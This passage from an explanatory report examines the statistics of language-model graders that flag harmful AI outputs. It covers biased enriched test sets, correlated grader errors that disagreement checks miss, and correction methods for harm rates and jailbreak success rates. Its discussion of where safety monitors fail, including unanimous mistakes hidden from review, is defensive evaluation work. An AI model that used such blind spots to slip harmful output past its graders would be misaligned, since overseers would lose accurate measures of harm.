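A makes 50 fewer mistakes than B on the contested outputs. But A wrongly flags about 282 (3%) of the 9,405 clear harmless outputs, compared with 9 for B. To match B's F1 in all traffic, A would have to flag no more than about 0.8% of the clear harmless outputs.

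Even the accuracy ranking reverses. This doesn't contradict the identity, because A and B disagree on at least 270 clear outputs, none of which are in the contested set. The team could find such disagreements without any labels by running both graders on ordinary traffic. Labelling a few dozen of them would then show that most of A's extra flags are false alarms.

A still has the higher balanced accuracy, because it catches 235 of the 295 harmful outputs and B catches 215. Each of the 20 extra catches comes with about 12 extra false alarms. A is the better choice only if missing a harmful output is more than about 12 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

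### When one grader's failures fill the set

A test set built from one grader's mistakes puts that grader at a disadvantage, even if the set also contains ordinary cases. Suppose graders A and B each make 200 mistakes on 10,000 outputs and share 120 of them. A team builds a test set from A's 200 mistakes and 200 random outputs. On average, A would be 49% accurate on this set and B 69%, although both are 98% accurate in use.

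*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this handicap with 18 language models and four datasets. The filtering algorithm trains simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and removes the examples that these classifiers usually get right. On one dataset of sentence pairs, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%.

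When Phang and colleagues filtered the data with a model and then tested that model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also depended on which model had done the filtering. They suggest that the filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the scores may be so close to chance that a few answers could change the order.

Their filter also favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparisons depended heavily on disputed labels. Filtering with several models might spread the handicap more evenly, but they note that it would not solve the label problem.

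They found a similar handicap in two sets of examples that people had written to fool RoBERTa-Large. That model scored well below chance on both sets, while most others scored at about chance.

### Are the same cases hard for every grader?

If graders fail on the same cases, a set built from some graders' failures will also be hard for a grader that wasn't used to build it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests this with JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 responses on which at most one of four graders matched the human label.

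The four graders' scores on this set are weak evidence of how good they are, because their accuracies can't add up to more than 100% and so average at most 25%, however good the graders are elsewhere. A fifth grader has no such limit, so scoring above 25% would not show that it was better than the other four.

The researchers avoided this problem by leaving out one grader at a time, selecting hard responses with the other three and then testing the one left out. Three of the four graders were right on 51% to 59% of the whole balanced set, but on only 17% to 30% of the responses that all the others got wrong. On responses that exactly one of the others got right, all four graders were right 34% to 45% of the time.

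The researchers conclude that the set captures failures common to all the graders. But accuracy could drop this way even if no particular responses were especially hard. Suppose each grader catches 90% of harmful responses and passes only 20% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are otherwise independent. Each would be right on 55% of a balanced set. Nearly all the responses that three of them got wrong would be harmless, so the fourth would be right on about 20% of those responses. A shared tendency to flag too much could therefore explain much of the drop, and this is plausible here because StrongREJECT had already flagged every response.

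### Disagreement as an alarm

A team that has people review only the outputs on which a panel of graders disagrees will miss the mistakes that all the graders share, and there can be many such mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models on 1,000 sentence pairs. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority verdict was wrong on 37% of the 681 pairs where they disagreed and on 9% of the 319 where they were unanimous. Kohli estimates that unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time if the models' errors had been independent.

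Reviewing the disagreements would have uncovered about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but would have required checking two-thirds of the items. Kohli deliberately included many items that divided people. In ordinary traffic, graders agree far more often, and more of their mistakes may be unanimous. If a panel agreed on 9,500 of 10,000 outputs and was wrong on 2% of those, it would make 190 unanimous mistakes, compared with 185 on the other 500 at the 37% error rate for disagreements in Kohli's data.

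The value of the alarm depends on how strongly the graders' errors are correlated. If two graders each have an error rate of e, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then disagreement reveals this share of either grader's mistakes:

(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured these quantities for three models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about safety, their average error rate was 29% and the average correlation between their errors was 0.60. Comparing two graders with those figures would reveal only 28% of each one's mistakes, compared with 71% if their errors were independent.

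Pairing a strong grader with a weaker, less similar one can reveal more of the strong grader's mistakes, but it also gives people more disagreements to check. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.44 among six leading models and only 0.07 between those models and smaller open ones. Given the models' average accuracies, two leading models would disagree on 11% of items, and checking those items would reveal about 50% of each model's mistakes. A leading model and a smaller one would disagree on 35% of items, because the smaller model makes many more mistakes of its own, and checking those would reveal about 57% of the leading model's mistakes.

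Some errors that graders seem to share are errors in the human labels. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three graders all contradicted the human preference on 15.8% of comparisons, when the figure would have been 3.5% if their disagreements with people had been independent. Each preference came from a single user, so one unusual choice could cause all three graders to be counted as wrong. The JEV review found the same problem on HaluEval, where most of the mistakes that both graders seemed to share were wrong labels. Label error is a less convincing explanation for Kohli's results, because each label came from 100 people.

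High confidence doesn't rule out shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Li et al., 2026) reports that three inexpensive language models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. A team that checks only disagreements and low-confidence verdicts would miss most of these errors, so it would also need to check a random sample of the outputs on which its graders confidently agree. At Kohli's error rate, about nine in 100 unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

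## Can error rates from an enriched set correct a reported rate of harm?

The share of outputs that a grader flags differs from the share that are harmful, because the grader misses some harmful outputs and flags some harmless ones. A team that knows the grader's sensitivity and false positive rate can calculate the true share from the flagged share. But if the team measured those error rates on contested cases, the result is usually wrong and sometimes an impossible value.

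### From the flagged rate to the rate of harm

Let m be the share of outputs that the grader flags and p the share that are harmful. With sensitivity s and false positive rate f,

m = sp + f(1 − p).

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published an estimator for medical screening that solves this equation for p:

p = (m − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a grader flags 4% of traffic, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, so f is 2%. The estimated rate of harm is 0.02 / 0.88, or about 2.3%.

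Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen estimator to language models used as graders. They measure s and f on a calibration set, a group of outputs with both human labels and grader verdicts. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, had criticised the estimator for treating a test's accuracy as certain. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval therefore includes the uncertainty in s and f. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, it uses

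variance of p ≈ [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of outputs graded, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful calibration cases. If n is very large and the calibration set has 100 cases of each class, the standard error in the example is 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval then runs from zero to about 5.3%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because nearly 98% of the traffic is harmless.

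Lee and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing the calibration set between the classes, using rough error rates from a small pilot sample:

n₀ / n₁ ≈ (1/m − 1) √(f / (1 − s)).

In the example, this gives about 11 harmless cases for every harmful one. With 400 labels, the standard error would be 0.8 points, compared with 1.1 for an even split. The rule is easiest to apply to a pool that already has labels, because a team doesn't know an output's true class until someone labels it.

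The correction may not be worth making. If people labelled 400 random outputs from the traffic and the team ignored the grader, the standard error would be about 0.75 points, slightly lower than under either plan. Lee and colleagues found a similar result when they tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

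### Class balance and difficulty

Over-sampling by true class does not bias the Rogan-Gladen estimator, because it leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged. A calibration set with 200 random cases of each class still gives an average estimate of 2.3%. When Lee and colleagues varied the share of positive cases in a simulated calibration set from 25% to 75%, the estimate stayed unbiased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this property with real grader verdicts and calls it a "genuine advantage". But the paper's own method, which calibrates continuous scores, needed far fewer labels.

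Lee and colleagues assume that harmful outputs are as easy to recognise in the calibration set as in the traffic, and that harmless ones are too. A set of contested cases breaks that assumption. If the same grader has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 75% on contested cases, the formula gives

(0.04 − 0.25) / (0.70 − 0.25) = −0.47,

a rate of harm of minus 47%. As with the questionnaires described earlier, the flagged rate alone shows that these error rates don't apply, because with them it would be at least 25%.

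Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of the error. If s and f are the grader's error rates in the traffic and s₀ and f₀ are those in the calibration set, the estimate is off by

[p(s − s₀) + (1 − p)(f − f₀)] / (s₀ − f₀).

In the example, the wrong sensitivity adds about 1 percentage point and the wrong false positive rate subtracts about 50. So when harm is rare, a team that enriches its calibration set should be most careful about which harmless cases it includes.

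The team can at least tell from a negative estimate that something is wrong. But if the grader flagged 35% of the responses in a red-team test, correcting with the natural error rates would give 37.5% and correcting with the contested ones would give 22%, which doesn't look suspicious. Izbicki and colleagues note that the estimator often gives negative results in antibody surveys, and *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* uses a version that replaces them with zero. Small negative values can arise by chance when a disease is rare, but replacing −47% with zero would hide a serious mismatch.

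The formula also fails when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, describes a batch in which the grader found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. When m is zero, the estimate is zero or negative regardless of the grader's sensitivity.

Sampling weights can correct for the enrichment of the calibration set if the team also sampled some clear cases. In the earlier population of 10,000 outputs, 295 are harmful and the grader flags 445. The correction formula gives a harm rate of −99% with the unweighted error rates from the enriched set, and the correct 2.95% with the weighted ones. But the weighted labels already give 2.95% without the formula. The formula is more useful for later traffic that the grader has scored but nobody has labelled, provided the weighted error rates still apply.

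Another approach, suggested by Lee and colleagues, is to correct the flagged rate within each stratum and then combine the results. This allows for a change in the share of contested cases, but it can be very imprecise. On the contested outputs in that population, the grader has a sensitivity of 60%, a false positive rate of 45% and a flagged rate of 51%, so the formula gives (0.51 − 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.45), which is the correct 40%. If the team had measured the false positive rate as 48%, about one standard error too high, the estimate would have been 25%.

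### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the flagged rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Like the difference estimator described earlier, it adds a correction measured on the labelled outputs:

p = m + average of (human label − grader's verdict) over the labelled outputs,

where 1 means harmful and 0 means harmless.

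This method works only if the labelled outputs are a random sample of the traffic or are weighted to represent it. The next table applies both methods to the grader that flags 4% of traffic, ignoring sampling error.

| Calibration set | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of traffic | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Half harmful, random within each class | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| Contested cases only, 40% harmful | −47% | 1.0% |
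| Random within strata that cover all traffic, weighted | 2.3% | 2.3% |

In the second row, people find harm in 50% of the calibration set and the grader flags 46%, so the method adds four points. It should subtract about two, because false alarms outnumber missed harms in the traffic. In the third row, people find 40% and the grader flags 43%. The resulting estimate of 1.0% looks more believable than −47%, but it is less than half the true rate.

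Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect. Their proof assumes that the team chooses cases for labeling completely at random. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader's verdicts less influence when they are unreliable and is usually even more precise.

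They compared the methods on votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with human labels for a random 10% of each comparison. The 90% confidence intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with the original method and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen. A width of 0.96 covers almost the whole possible range from 0 to 1. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels in each comparison would alone have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so even PPI++ seems to have added no precision here.

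The two teams recommend different methods largely because they expect different calibration sets. Lee and colleagues want to reuse an old set whose class balance differs from the new data, while Chen and colleagues have a fresh random sample and leave such shifts to future work. A set of contested cases without weights satisfies neither assumption. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that prediction-powered inference does not address labels that depend on past decisions. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), extended versions of the method can handle unequal labelling probabilities if, as with ordinary weighting, every kind of case has a real chance of getting a label. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* describes one such extension, which uses inverse-odds weights.

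*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's two error rates together, but keeps the error rates within limits calculated from the labelled data. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, it reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, and a version with separate limits for different levels of grader confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

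The limits are estimates and don't guarantee the grader's error rates. The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same population. Shen and colleagues show that more data will not remove the bias if the team fixes the error rates at wrong values. When failures are rare, most of that bias comes from a wrong false positive rate. At a failure rate of 2.3%, an error in the false positive rate shifts the corrected rate about 43 times as much as an equally large error in sensitivity. Limits from contested cases, centred near 25% in the example, would probably exclude the true false positive rate of 2%.

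### Carrying error rates from one model to another

A team that evaluates many models can label fewer outputs by measuring a grader's error rates on one model's outputs and reusing them for the rest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also reused error rates when it had GPT-5.4 judge whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The study measured the grader's sensitivity (87%) and specificity (97%) on 164 pairs, then used those rates to correct the grader's verdicts on 65,704. None of the 164 pairs compared two human reviewers, and the study says it is "plausible but untested" that the error rates still applied to such pairs.

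Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption with exam questions whose answers were known. A grader, Mistral Large, read the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and judged whether it led to the right answer. On biology questions it recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was in fact slightly more accurate:

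| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 points | – |
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

When the grader has the same error rates on both models, the false positive rate cancels and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by s − f. As long as the grader is better than chance, the correction makes the gap larger but can't change which model is ahead. Here, it divides a raw gap of −12.7 points by 0.38. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead.

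Fiedler advises teams to measure s − f separately for each model before sharing error rates between models. On biology the values were 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning against sharing. On maths questions the difference between the models' values could have been chance, but sharing still gave Gemma a deficit of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero, when the two models were almost equal. The check can therefore show that two models differ too much to share error rates, but finding no clear difference doesn't establish that they are similar enough.

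A grader's error rates can differ between models even if the models' identities are hidden from it, because the models produce different kinds of output. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three graders that judged whether AI agents had completed web tasks. The graders' sensitivity was 84% to 88% for the shortest third of the agents' records and 18% to 48% for the longest third. An agent that succeeds slowly would therefore get less credit than one that succeeds quickly.

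In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues gave the Rogan-Gladen estimator the exact average error rates of the calibration population. Its estimates were still off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs. When they instead added human labels for a random sample of each agent's records and weighted them using their known chances of selection, the bias was below 0.3 points.

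They also tried measuring error rates separately for 48 kinds of record, defined by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the evaluated records belonged to a kind with at least five labels in each class, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, those figures were 80% and 7.7 points. A random audit of 12% of the records kept the average error at about 2 points.

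### An interval from −15 to +20 points

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how imprecise a correction can be with a small calibration set. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. The study compared how often they made unsupported claims after a neutral follow-up and after one that confidently insisted the subject was real.

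The automatic grader found such claims in 39.7% of responses to the neutral prompt and 51.0% of responses to the confident one, a difference of 11.3 points. A second language model, used as the reference, labelled the same responses and found a difference of 7.0 points. Crayton then tried to correct the automatic figures with error rates from a separate audit of 48 responses per prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

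The result depends on very few cases. For the confident prompt, the audit contained 28 responses without an unsupported claim, and the grader wrongly flagged five of them. If it had flagged six, the corrected difference would have been about half a point.

The interval also leaves out uncertainty about whether the grader's error rates were the same in the calibration responses as in the target responses. Crayton had to assume they were, because the calibration responses were not sampled from the target responses. A larger audit would narrow the interval without testing that assumption. Prediction-powered inference would need the same assumption if it used the separate audit. Labelling the target responses directly removed the need for it, although the reference labels came from a language model and could also be wrong.

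### Multiplying by precision

A simpler correction is to multiply the reported attack success rate by the grader's precision. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) does this, which removed about 16% of the reported successes for one classifier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes the same adjustment, and in one comparison the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction.

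Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but does not add missed harms. The full correction is

p = m × precision / s.

In the example of the grader that flags 4% of traffic, precision is 51%, so 2.05% of traffic is both flagged and harmful. Dividing that by the sensitivity of 90% gives the true rate of harm, 2.3%. Dividing by the sensitivity changes the rate only slightly here, but it would change it a lot for the language-model graders in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, whose main error was missing harmful responses.

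If a standard evaluation counts an attack as successful when the grader flags any of many attempts, the precision for a single response is not enough to correct the reported success rate. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success, but five flagged responses to the same request have a 71% chance of including at least one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

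Precision measured on one sample is also less likely to hold on another than sensitivity or specificity, because it changes with prevalence. Suppose 30% of a model's responses to a set of attacks are harmful, and a safety update reduces this to 1%. If the grader's sensitivity stays at 90% and its specificity at 98%, its precision falls from 95% to 31%. A team that multiplied the new flagged rate of 2.9% by the old precision would report a harm rate of 2.7%, almost three times the true rate.

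This can also distort comparisons between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates can be meaningfully compared when the underlying quantities are comparable and each reported rate validly measures its own quantity. A rate corrected with another model's precision may not meet the second condition.

A sample of hard cases can cause the opposite error, making the corrected rate too low. In Crayton's study, the grader's precision for the neutral prompt was 67% in an audit that over-sampled difficult responses and 96% in a balanced audit, though both figures come from small samples. Multiplying the reported rate of 39.7% by the precision from the difficult sample gives 26%, and using the balanced sample gives 38%. The rate based on the reference labels was 40%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* advises researchers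 to measure precision and sensitivity on a human-labelled subset of the data used to calculate their reported success rate.
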